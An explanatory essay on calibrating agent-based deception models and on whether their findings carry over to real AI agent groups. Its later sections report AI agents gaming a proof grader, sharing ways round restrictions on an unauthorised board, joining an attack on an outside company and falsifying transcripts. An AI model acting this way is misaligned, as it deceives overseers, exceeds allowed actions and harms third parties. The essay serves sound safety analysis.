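Suppose a researcher has groups of people play the example model's game for its usual payoffs. Some participants start as deceivers, and anyone may switch later. Deception tends to spread in groups where more than half start as deceivers and to die out in the others, so the observed tipping point is 0.50. The researcher set the payoffs but doesn't know the detection rate q or the cost of deception k, which here is the effort of lying, expressed in points.

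Calibration starts with a choice of target patterns. The tipping point is one, but *Agent-Based Modelling for Urban Analytics* (2022) warns that a single pattern at a single scale isn't enough when patterns at several scales interact. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) sets out a strategy ecologists use for this, called pattern-oriented modelling. Railsback, a co-author, says in *Two new papers* (2005), an announcement of that article, that observed patterns can help modellers decide how complex a model should be and test theories of how individuals behave. In the deception game, the researcher could record the tipping point, how much participants differ from one another, and how each responds to being deceived.

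The next step is to measure the distance between simulated and observed values. Patterns come in different units, so a common method is to divide each difference by the uncertainty of the observation and sum the squares of the results. If a parameter setting misses the tipping point by 0.10 when the uncertainty is 0.05, and misses the cooperation rate by one percentage point when the uncertainty is two, its distance is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25.

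The program then searches for settings that give a small distance. According to *Half a billion simulations* (2015), geographers generally did this by trial and error. The paper instead presents an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best settings, varies them and tries again. As its title indicates, calibrating one model this way took half a billion runs.

A search for the single best setting doesn't show how many others fit almost as well. Approximate Bayesian computation does. The program draws settings at random from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the researcher thought plausible beforehand. It runs the model at each setting and keeps those whose output lies within a chosen tolerance of the data. The kept settings approximate the updated distribution:

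P(setting | data) ∝ P(output close to the data | setting) × P(setting).

Bayesian statistics normally requires a formula for the probability of the data at each parameter setting. Agent-based models rarely provide one, so here simulation runs replace the formula.

If the prior in the deception game is uniform over detection rates from 0.4 to 0.8 and costs from 0 to 0.4, and the program keeps every setting with a tipping point within 0.02 of 0.50, it keeps about 22 of every 1,000 draws. Collecting 1,000 acceptable settings therefore takes about 45,000 draws. *Automatic Calibration of Dynamic and Heterogeneous Parameters in Agent-based Model* (2019) also reports that the method needs tens of thousands of evaluations for large models. To save runs, *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) first rules out parameter regions that clearly can't match the data,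 then applies approximate Bayesian computation to the rest using fast surrogates.

Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, found that Bayesian estimation consistently beat methods that only minimise a distance. But he concluded that no current technique could definitively calibrate large-scale models.

The last step is to test the model on data that weren't used to fit it. The researcher might calibrate it on half the groups and predict the outcomes of the other half.

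### Two settings that fit equally well

The kept settings in the deception game have detection rates from 0.44 to 0.61, and their costs cover the entire range from 0 to 0.4. They lie close to the line

k = 1.5 − 2.5q,

on which the tipping point is exactly 0.50. One point on this line is q = 0.60 with k = 0, and another is q = 0.55 with k = 0.125. The data can't distinguish people who detect more lies from people who detect fewer but find lying harder work.

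*Large Population Models* (2025) attributes this problem to randomness and to data that cover only a small part of a system. In the example model, measuring the tipping point exactly would not remove the ambiguity, because one number can't determine two parameters.

The difference between the two settings matters when conditions change. Suppose the researcher gives deceivers a ready-made script that fools people as often as before but takes no effort. The tipping point stays at 0.50 under the first setting, where deception already took no effort, but falls to 0.31 under the second. A group that starts with 40% deceivers would therefore stay honest under the first setting and turn deceptive under the second.

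Holding back half the original groups wouldn't have exposed this, because both settings predict the same tipping point for those groups too. The final test should use data from conditions that differ from the original ones in the way that matters to the model's user.

The researcher can also separate the settings by measuring the detection rate directly, from how often honest participants defect against deceivers. About 1,500 such meetings give a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, half the gap between 0.55 and 0.60. Using the overall cooperation rate instead takes about 22,000 moves for the same confidence, because with 50% deceivers the two settings predict similar rates, 35% and 36.25%. Once q is known, the researcher can read k off the line, but an error of 0.025 in q becomes an error of about 0.06 in k.

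### Fake news and the epidemic curve

*Information-theoretic models of deception* describes the waves of deceivers in its fake-news simulation as very close to behaviour observed on social media.

Kopp and colleagues fitted an equation like those used for epidemics to the share of simulated agents with each behaviour. In this equation, agents change behaviour either spontaneously or after meeting others. The fit used no social-media data. Earlier researchers had fitted epidemic equations to Twitter traffic, and Kopp and colleagues argue that the simulation resembles Twitter because equations of the same family describe both.

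That is a weak test because the family is flexible enough to fit many very different curves. With three behaviours, the equation has up to nine adjustable coefficients for each, or 27 in all. The standard epidemic model, in which people go from susceptible to infected to recovered, has two.

Almost any strategy that spreads by copying or reproduction can also be expected to grow like an epidemic. Under the replicator equation, a strategy with share s and a constant payoff lead a grows at a rate of a × s(1 − s). The simplest epidemic model has the same formula, with s as the infected share and a as the infection rate. Open defectors, who deceive no one, can therefore spread along the same kind of curve.

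The article reports, as a measure of quality, that the fitted shares were "conserved to 4 decimal places", meaning that their total hardly changed. But if the simulated shares always add up to one, the total stays constant even when the fit is poor. This is because the shares' rates of change then add up to zero, and fitting every rate by least squares to the same terms preserves that sum.

A stronger test would calibrate the simulation on some real episodes of fake news, use it to predict others, and compare its predictions with those of a version in which agents can't deceive. The test would also need to convert generations to hours, because deceivers in the simulation multiply by having offspring, whereas a false story spreads when people share it. The article notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had studied the cost of deception on social media in detail. This cost, which influenced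 the simulation's results more than any other parameter, therefore had no measured value.

### A human average without human individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated agents with people. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which participants repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. The researchers put language-model agents on the same networks with the same payoffs. They called the moves "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

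Nine language models produced very different levels of cooperation on a grid of 625 agents. The researchers continued with Llama 4, which came closest to the human average there. Its fit on the grid is therefore partly a result of selection, and the other conditions are a fairer test. These used an uneven network, where agents had 2 to 16 neighbours, and versions of both the grid and the uneven network in which neighbours changed every round. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

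| Condition | People: average (spread) | Agents: average (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

As in the human groups, cooperation in the simulation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it was similar on both fixed networks. But the match was loose, with a typical error on the fixed grid of about 10 percentage points, more than a quarter of the average human cooperation rate. The simulation also matched the overall trend in cooperation better than the changes from round to round.

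Individual agents were too similar in three of the four conditions. A second model, Qwen3, also produced too narrow a range, as did Llama 4 at varied sampling temperatures. These results fit a wider complaint from earlier reviews, reported in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), that language-model agents converge on an "average persona".

As a baseline, the researchers simulated agents that ignored their neighbours and cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the human average. They then measured how far individual cooperation rates would have to shift, on average, to reproduce the human distribution. With changing neighbours on the grid, the shift was 0.125 for the baseline and 0.136 for the language model. On the fixed uneven network, it was 0.074 for the baseline and 0.091 for the language model. The baseline did better on the uneven network because it started from the human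 average. The language model's shift of 0.091 equals the gap between the two averages in the table, so its agents there cooperated too little rather than too uniformly.

The largest mismatch was in how agents responded to others. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely an agent was to cooperate, given its own last move and the share of its neighbours that had just cooperated. For agents on the fixed grid that had cooperated in the previous round, this probability differed from that of humans by 39 percentage points on average. Agents that had defected responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from humans.

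Some participants in the human experiment may have played at random, so the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with ones that chose between the two moves with equal probability. On both fixed networks, the rises and falls in simulated cooperation then matched the human data more closely. When neighbours changed, the average error mostly fell, but simulated cooperation over time matched the human data less closely. On the fixed grid, the error in responses after cooperation fell by about a third but remained large.

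Part of this improvement would occur even if the other agents behaved exactly as before. Random agents cooperate half the time, so mixing them into the grid would raise average cooperation from 29% to about 33% and the spread from 7 to at least 10 points. The researchers also chose the 20% figure after comparing several values with the same human data. They describe it as an illustration, not a correction that makes the model human-like.

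Nobody in this experiment could deceive, but the mismatch in responses would matter for deception because a deceiver's income depends on how partners react after they have cooperated and been exploited. A simulated population could therefore have the right average level of cooperation but the wrong tipping point.

### How researchers usually check such simulations

Few studies of language-model agents make such detailed comparisons. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers in which interacting language-model agents were meant to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether a conversation seemed believable, and 22 used them as their main evidence. The judge was sometimes a language model. Roughly half included some objective comparison with outside evidence,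 but most relied on a single simulation run. One person classified all the papers, so a second coder could have produced slightly different counts.

Larooij and Törnberg propose three minimum requirements for a validation test. It must concern the mechanism or outcome that the model is supposed to explain, the evidence must come from people, and the result must hold over several runs. By this standard, realistic-sounding lies are poor evidence for a model of how deception destroys cooperation. Better evidence would be data on how often people believe such lies and what they do after discovering one. The fake-news simulation meets the third requirement, with 30 runs per setting, but fails the second because its evidence does not come from people. The comparison with human players is strong on the second requirement, and its checks on individual behaviour address the first.

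The review also warns that a language model may reproduce a well-known social pattern only because its training data described the pattern, a problem that also arises with familiar games.

Cost helps explain the single runs. At June 2025 prices, Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation with 100 agents costs $5 per run with a very cheap model and $100 with a more capable one. Varying two parameters over ten values each, with ten repeat runs, requires 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000, although the article mistakenly gives the second figure as $500,000.

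The review concludes that these simulations currently lack both the clarity of simple models and the empirical support of data-driven ones, and suggests they may be most useful for developing ideas at an early stage.

### When tuning can't fix the model

If a calibrated model still doesn't match the data, either the search was too short or the rules can't produce the pattern. *Model Capacity Frontier* (Zhao, Li and Shirado, 2026) proposes a way to tell which. The modeller first fixes a range for every parameter, based on theory or on measurements other than the patterns to be matched. A program then samples many settings within these ranges and records a separate error for each pattern.

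One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every pattern and better on at least one. Suppose three settings have errors of (2, 5), (5, 1) and (6, 6) on two patterns. Neither of the first two dominates the other, because each has the lower error on one pattern, but both dominate the third. The frontier consists of the settings that no other setting dominates, which are the best compromises the rules allow. Combining the errors into a single total distance would hide these compromises in the weights given to the patterns.

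Zhao and colleagues tested the method on about 12,300 people leaving a university ceremony in a stadium, which they filmed in 2025 and 2026. They compared the number of people in one area over time, where those people were and which way they walked, and scored each setting by the year it matched less well. In the conventional model, everyone waits for a random delay and then walks to the nearest exit. The simulated crowd thinned out too fast, falling to half its peak in 7.8 minutes instead of more than 11, even though the best settings already used nearly the longest delay the films allowed. The error in walking direction stayed between 1.15 and 1.47 across all 512 settings, where 0 is perfect and 1 means walking at right angles to the real crowd. No setting came close, so the rule about exits had to change.

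In the next version, a language model chose each agent's destination and coordinated families. A third version let families gather at particular places before leaving. The table shows the median change in error over 16 matched settings, where negative numbers mean the error fell.

| Change to the model | Number present | Location | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses destinations | +81 people | +0.91 m | −0.31 |
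| Families can also gather | −276 people | −1.18 m | +0.19 |
| Both changes together | −223 people | −0.45 m | −0.13 |

The first change made two of the three errors worse, but it exposed a fault that calibrating the original model would never have revealed. People in that model didn't linger as they should have, but unrealistic queues at the nearest exits kept them in the area longer and partly offset this error. When the language model spread people over more exits, the queues shrank and no longer offset it.

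The evidence for the final version is weaker. The researchers chose the gathering places partly from the same films they then used to score the model, so some improvement in location was likely. They tested each version with a language model at only 16 settings, with one run per setting. No version used simple rules for choosing exits and gathering, so the gains may not require a language model. Zhao and colleagues plan to test the final version on the 2027 ceremony, which will provide the first data that did not influence its design.

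In the example model, no cost of deception makes a mixture of honest people and deceivers stable at a constant detection rate of 0.6. If researchers measured that rate and also observed the two groups coexisting stably, the modeller would need a new rule, such as detection that improves as deceivers become more common.

### Which parameters can researchers measure?

When researchers measure a parameter directly, they do not need to infer it from the model's output. Some parameters of a deception model are much easier to measure this way than others.

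| Parameter | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | set them in an experiment, or record gains and losses | people also care about guilt, fairness or revenge |
| Contact patterns | fix the network, or record who deals with whom | records miss contacts made elsewhere |
| Detection rate | show people known lies and count how many they catch | people look harder for lies when they expect them |
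| Cost of deception | charge a fee for lying in an experiment | outside the laboratory, effort and risk are hard to price |
| Share of undetected deceivers | no direct measurement | successful deceivers look honest |

The share of deceivers is the hardest parameter to estimate because the data leave out deceivers who are never caught. Suppose each member of a community has one meeting in which a deceiver could be caught, and 12% of members are caught. This percentage is the share of deceivers multiplied by the detection rate, so it fits a share of 20% with a detection rate of 0.6, 15% with 0.8, or 30% with 0.4. A laboratory estimate of the detection rate would determine the share of deceivers only if people caught lies as often in the community as in the laboratory.

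Two independent investigators can estimate how many deceivers neither of them has caught. Suppose one catches 12 deceivers, the other catches 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second investigator has then found half of the first one's deceivers. If that investigator also finds half of all deceivers, there are 20 in total, and 4 have escaped both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. But it assumes that all deceivers are equally easy to catch. If there were another ten whom neither investigator could catch, the lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 20 instead of 30.

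## Do the findings carry over to real AI systems?

In the example model, honest agents with a detection rate of 0.6 hold off deceivers until about three-quarters of the population deceives. A company that runs a large group of AI agents might conclude that a few dishonest ones will do little harm. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Each AI agent behaves like one of the model's types.
2. Agents meet as the matching rule specifies.
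3. The deceiver share is a stable quantity that someone could measure and compare with d*.
4. Strategies spread as the imitation rule specifies.
5. The outcome that the model records, usually the share of cooperative moves, is the one people care about.

If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. Laboratory studies of language-model deception provide little evidence about most of these premises, because the researchers fix the roles and contacts in advance. Two events in 2026 are more informative. In both, large groups of AI agents cheated although nobody had given them the role of cheater.

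### One model, four kinds of behaviour

Google DeepMind asked 100 agents, all running its language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that every agent's instructions forbade cheating. The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library, to which the program added every proof that an automatic grader accepted.

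After about an hour the group had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. The method spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

| What the agents did | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| cheated and disregarded the rule | 9% |
| hesitated at first, then cheated | 5% |
| refused to cheat and raised the alarm | 24% |
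| never noticed | 62% |

The cheating agents were deceivers in the sense used so far, since their false proofs looked like contributions to the library. But they were not a separate type, because the same language model produced all four kinds of behaviour and some agents moved from one to another during the run. Only the first agent to solve a problem got credit for it, and the agents that changed sides had either seen false proofs go unpunished or lost problems to cheats while working on honest proofs. A deceiver of a fixed type cannot respond to such pressure, but the opportunist sketched earlier could, because it lies only when it expects to gain.

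The agents that reported the cheating resemble the interrogators in the simulation by Sarkadi and colleagues, except that nobody had assigned them the job. They audited proofs, warned others and filed complaints, and one stopped proving theorems in protest. The cheating continued because they could not remove a false proof or penalise anyone, and nobody read the complaints during the run. In the example model, an honest agent that recognises a deceiver automatically withholds cooperation, so detection always lowers the deceiver's payoff. Detection did not lower it in DeepMind's simulation, because a deceiver that nobody can penalise gets the same payoff whether or not others recognise it.

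The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The percentages come from a single run and could easily differ in another.

### Agents that find one another

The example model draws partners at random, but groups of working AI agents usually have a more rigid structure. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team writes that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals. In the first arrangement, one agent hands out tasks and the others return results. A deceiver at the top could mislead every agent below it, while one at the bottom could mislead only the agent it reports to. The share of deceivers would therefore be a poor guide to their effect unless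 their positions were also known.

Agents' actual contacts may also differ from those the designer specified. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations in which each agent was meant to work alone, so a simulation built from that design would have contained no interactions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

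Clark also describes an earlier incident in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, where they exchanged answers and ways to get around their restrictions.

The agents in the July incident did not meet at random either. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so agents inclined to cheat met one another much more often than they would have by chance. Such assortment protects cooperators in the donation game, but here it helped the cheats, who cooperated with one another against an outside target. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, a sacrifice like the cooperator's in the donation game.

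### The deceiver share depends on the task

About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, and if there were at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of them joined. The number of agents also changed from hour to hour as batches started and stopped. None of these figures corresponds to the starting share in the example model, where the population is closed and every agent can meet every other.

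The larger difficulty is that the share depends on the tasks as well as the agents. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given, by accident, a task with no legitimate solution. The first agent to cheat in DeepMind's simulation was also stuck on a problem. If a language model cheats on 1% of solvable tasks and 50% of impossible ones, it will cheat on about 2% of all tasks when 2% are impossible. The same model will cheat on about 21% when 40% are impossible.

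According to Anderson, OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual. A share measured under those conditions may not hold for the company's products.

A modeller could replace the fixed share d with a rule that makes deception depend on the task. The simulation would then need data on how often agents get stuck, which an operator can collect more easily than data on hidden dispositions.

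### A hundred copies are not a hundred independent agents

Most of the models described so far draw each agent's mistakes and lucky escapes independently. But copies of one language model have the same training, so an input that leads one copy to deceive may lead many others to do the same.

Suppose that each of n copies deceives with probability p in a given situation, and that the choices of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the deceiver share is then

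√(p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n).

With p = 0.2 and 100 independent agents, the standard deviation of the share is 4 percentage points, so the share nearly always stays close to 20%. A correlation of only 0.1 between agents raises the standard deviation to 13 points. Increasing the population to 10,000 would reduce it to 0.4 points if the agents were independent, but only to 12.7 points if they were correlated. In the example model, a large population almost never crosses the tipping point by chance, but size gives much less protection when the agents are correlated copies.

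Detection has the same weakness. In the example model, a lone deceiver has only a 17% chance of fooling enough of its ten partners to out-earn the honest agents. If the honest agents are copies that all respond to a given disguise in the same way, a disguise has a 40% chance of fooling all ten and otherwise fools none. Agents that copy a successful disguise will also fool every honest agent, so they earn more than honest agents at any deceiver share. The 75% tipping point therefore no longer protects honest agents from successful disguises, even though the average detection rate across all disguises is still 0.6.

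The evidence so far suggests that agents' choices are correlated but not identical. DeepMind's 100 agents ran on the same model but split four ways, perhaps because each had its own persona and saw different events. In the Hugging Face incident, which involved more than one model, most agents on the board at the peak took part. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed out one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious.

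Anderson describes two ways such failures could become correlated. Agents can influence one another, or many agents can encounter the same harmful feature of a shared environment, such as a widely used website. The second requires no communication, so cutting the links between agents would not prevent it. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. He also cites research in which the spread of bad behaviour between agents was easy to contain, and says it is still unclear how strongly it spread in the July incident.

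### Copying a method without copying a score

In the example model, each activated agent learns about one other agent and copies that agent if it earned more. If there is only one deceiver, on average one honest agent per tick compares itself with it. DeepMind's library instead showed every accepted proof to all 100 agents, so the whole group could learn from a single success.

The imitation rule therefore spreads information too slowly, but it also makes agents too ready to act on it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 used it and 24 refused, although cheating earned more credit. Under rule 6, every honest agent that compared itself with a higher-scoring cheat would have switched. More of DeepMind's agents might have switched eventually, but they ran out of problems after 27 minutes. A better rule would treat learning how to cheat and deciding to cheat as separate steps.

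Whether a method persists depends on what the system stores. Reading a library does not change the language model, so a fresh copy starts without the method unless a file or message carries it over. The agent that discovered DeepMind's flaw saved it in its notes for future runs. OpenAI cleared an early version of its agents' message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

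Behaviour can also spread more slowly, as developers build new models partly from the output and methods of older ones and customers choose which to use. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) takes this longer view. It asks which principles could keep a population of agents aligned with human interests while mutation keeps producing misaligned ones, and what would happen if agents' preferences evolved by natural selection. The replicator equation could be a reasonable approximation at that scale, but the payoff would be whatever developers and customers reward. They might drop a model after catching it in a lie, or keep it because its undetected lies make it look competent.

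### When cooperation is the problem

Agents in DeepMind's simulation solved all 71 problems, but they solved 34 of them (48%) by cheating. A count of solved problems would have missed this damage, and the share of agents that cheated, only 14%, would have understated it.

The July incident raises a more basic objection to the usual measure, which leaves out harm to outsiders. The agents shared discoveries, divided up work and made sacrifices for one another, so they were highly cooperative by the standards of the simulations described so far. But they harmed a company outside their group. The example model has no outsiders, so a modeller who wants to study such cases has to add them and subtract their losses from the agents' gains.

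The records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though always on a small scale. An outcome calculated from those transcripts would contain the errors. The investigators' figures are approximate because there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

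### Simulated customers and real ones

Researchers have directly measured part of the gap between simulation and reality for customer-service agents. In a test called τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who brings retail and airline requests to an agent. The agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and tells the customer everything the task requires.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026) compared these simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) summarises the results for the retail tasks. Replacing one simulated customer with another changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers also asked more questions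 than people did and were more polite. Agents served speakers of African American Vernacular English less successfully than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a simulation could predict the overall success rate correctly while being wrong about both hard and moderate tasks. An error of 9 points would also matter a great deal in a model with a tipping point. At a deception cost of 0.2, lowering the detection rate in the example model from 0.60 to 0.51 moves the tipping point from 75% to 45%, and raising the rate to 0.69 moves the tipping point to 90%.

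*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated customer with people on 165 tasks and keeps the agent and the scoring the same, to isolate the customer's effect. Modellers of deception could use the same design. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether a simulated customer follows the role that the test assigns to it. A customer that passes may still be unrealistic, because the role may not describe any real person. Similarly, showing that the agents in a deception model follow their programmed rules (verification) does not show that the model matches the real system (validation).

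### "Do AI agents trump human agency?"

Some papers with "AI" in the title describe simulations whose rules aren't specific to AI. *Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) simulates four fixed types of agent (cooperators, defectors, "super-reciprocators" and free riders) over 157,097 iterations. Cooperation persisted only when the resource availability setting was at least 6. Consensus formed at low population densities, while high densities led to fragmentation and competition. A measure called alignment stayed between 0.28 and 0.37.

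In his article about the study, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, he concludes that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at alignment and optimisation. The model does not support this because none of its four agent types represents a person whose agency could shrink. The types follow simple rules that could equally describe people or animals, and he himself compares their response to scarcity with that of human societies.

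Also, "alignment" in AI research usually refers to whether a system does what people intend, but in this simulation it measures how far the agents converge on common behaviour. Even on the simulation's definition, supporting the claim would require comparing more aligned agents with less aligned ones and measuring what people can still decide. But alignment stayed in the same narrow range under all conditions.

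He supports the wider argument with studies of automated hiring, in which software filters job candidates by fixed criteria. Those studies may well show that people lose discretion, but if so, the evidence comes from them, and the simulation only illustrates the idea. Running the simulation for more iterations doesn't strengthen the evidence, because its rules still don't include humans. The article calls the 157,000 iterations "agents", which makes the simulated society sound far larger than it is. The paper's abstract is more careful and warns that complex patterns produced by rules are not genuine intelligence or understanding.

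A model could address the question if it included human and AI decision-makers, let the AI systems become more capable, and recorded how often a human decision changed the outcome. Its result would still depend on the modeller's assumptions about how people decide when to delegate.

### Measure the agents instead?

Cecilia Elena Tilli would like researchers to spend less time on simulated dilemmas. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she argues that cooperation in them gives little reason to expect cooperation elsewhere. Simple games leave out too much, while in complicated ones it is hard to distinguish willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Language models respond to irrelevant changes in wording, and their training data probably included the classic games. They may also cooperate because they are poor at strategy, in which case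 more capable models might not. And they may behave differently when they recognise a test. The Next Web reports that one of DeepMind's agents suspected it was being tested.

She proposes studying specific properties of agents, such as how well they judge trustworthiness, whether they keep commitments even when doing so leaves them worse off, and whether they punish those who break norms. Researchers would have to find out how each property affects interactions and how strongly a given agent has it. They could test one property in many tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording. For deception, she distinguishes the ability to deceive from the tendency to do it. The example model does not separate the two, because its deceivers always deceive.

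The best reply is that a group can behave in ways that tests of its members do not reveal. Anderson, who works at the same foundation, calls safety "non-compositional" for this reason. He cites work showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group, and a study in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. DeepMind's converts are another example, because testing one of them alone would not have shown that it would cheat after watching others get away with it.

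In the example model, too, nobody could predict the outcome without knowing the starting share of deceivers, even if tests measured the detection rate and the cost of deception exactly.

Tilli accepts much of this. She notes that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and that simulated scenarios can test whether groups with known properties behave as predicted. She objects to using cooperation in a simulated game as an agent's safety test. The two approaches need each other, since measured properties could replace the invented parameters of a simulation. But those properties would have to include how agents respond to a group, and the tests would have to resemble working conditions more closely than most do now. *Agents of Chaos* describes existing agent safety tests as often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments.

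### When nobody knows the parameters

Until such measurements exist, a modeller can show how much the answer depends on what is missing. EleutherAI, an AI research group, does this in a model of the AI systems that help to build later AI systems. It uses equations instead of individual agents, and divides the work into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool that makes its successors harder to oversee. If u is the uncooperative share of the work, it changes according to

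rate of change of u = γ × (uncooperative share of new production − u),

where γ measures how quickly new systems replace old ones. The uncooperative pool grows by reproducing itself and by "leakage", meaning uncooperative behaviour that cooperative developers produce by accident. Detection and repair remove part of both. Leakage therefore plays a role similar to mutation in the simulations, because it keeps producing what selection removes.

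With EleutherAI's central estimates, u rises from 5% to about 25%. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk, but acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It also says that several important parameters rest on weak, indirect evidence. For example, nobody knows whether uncooperative systems reproduce more or less effectively than cooperative ones. The central estimate therefore treats them as equal, and the simulations sample wide ranges in both directions.

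Across those ranges, uncooperative work sometimes stays rare and sometimes takes over. Any one of three changes would bring the long-run share just below 10%: halving the leakage, making uncooperative systems about 30% less effective at reproducing, or making detection and repair three to six times as effective. These comparisons are more useful than the 25% figure because they show what researchers should measure and what developers could try to change.

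As in any sweep, the proportion of runs that end badly depends on the chosen ranges, so it is not the probability of a bad outcome. Every run also uses the same equations, in which repair never removes cooperative work by mistake and leakage stays constant. EleutherAI lists both as limitations. It also treats all observed misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which it says is not true today.

Evidence does support one of the model's predictions, that newer audits of an old AI system should reveal more misbehaviour than earlier ones. EleutherAI found this pattern in documents that Anthropic publishes about its models. But anyone who expects audits to improve would predict the same, so this is only weak evidence about whether the uncooperative share will reach 25%. Observed misbehaviour may not be enough to tell either, because the model's safe and unsafe futures look almost alike early on, just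 as different settings can fit equally well in calibration.

### What transfers best and worst

Mechanisms carry over best because they depend on the fewest assumptions. In Sarkadi and colleagues' simulation, voluntary police lost out to agents that left policing to others. The same can happen wherever checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, whatever the exact payoffs. DeepMind's agents faced this problem when they audited false proofs while rivals collected the credit. An operator can respond by giving auditors credit and the power to remove false proofs, then test whether this helps.

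The warning that thresholds may exist also carries over fairly well to real systems. A threshold can arise whenever cheating becomes more attractive as more agents cheat, and some of the DeepMind agents that turned to cheating cited that pressure. An hour of honest work gave no sign that cheating would spread over the next 27 minutes. An operator therefore has reason to test groups with different numbers of cheating agents, and to be wary of assuming that twice as many will do twice the damage.

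The exact value of a threshold is the finding least likely to carry over to real systems, because it depends on all of the model's assumptions. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models proposers, who offer to divide a sum, and receivers, who accept or refuse. When success only weakly influences whom agents copy, a single AI receiver is enough to make all the human players fair. In another case, a mixture such as 20 AI receivers and 38 AI proposers achieves the same outcome as a larger group of a single type. These numbers hold for simulated populations in which the strength of that influence is known. Companies don't know this strength for their customers, so they can't use these results to decide how many agents to deploy.
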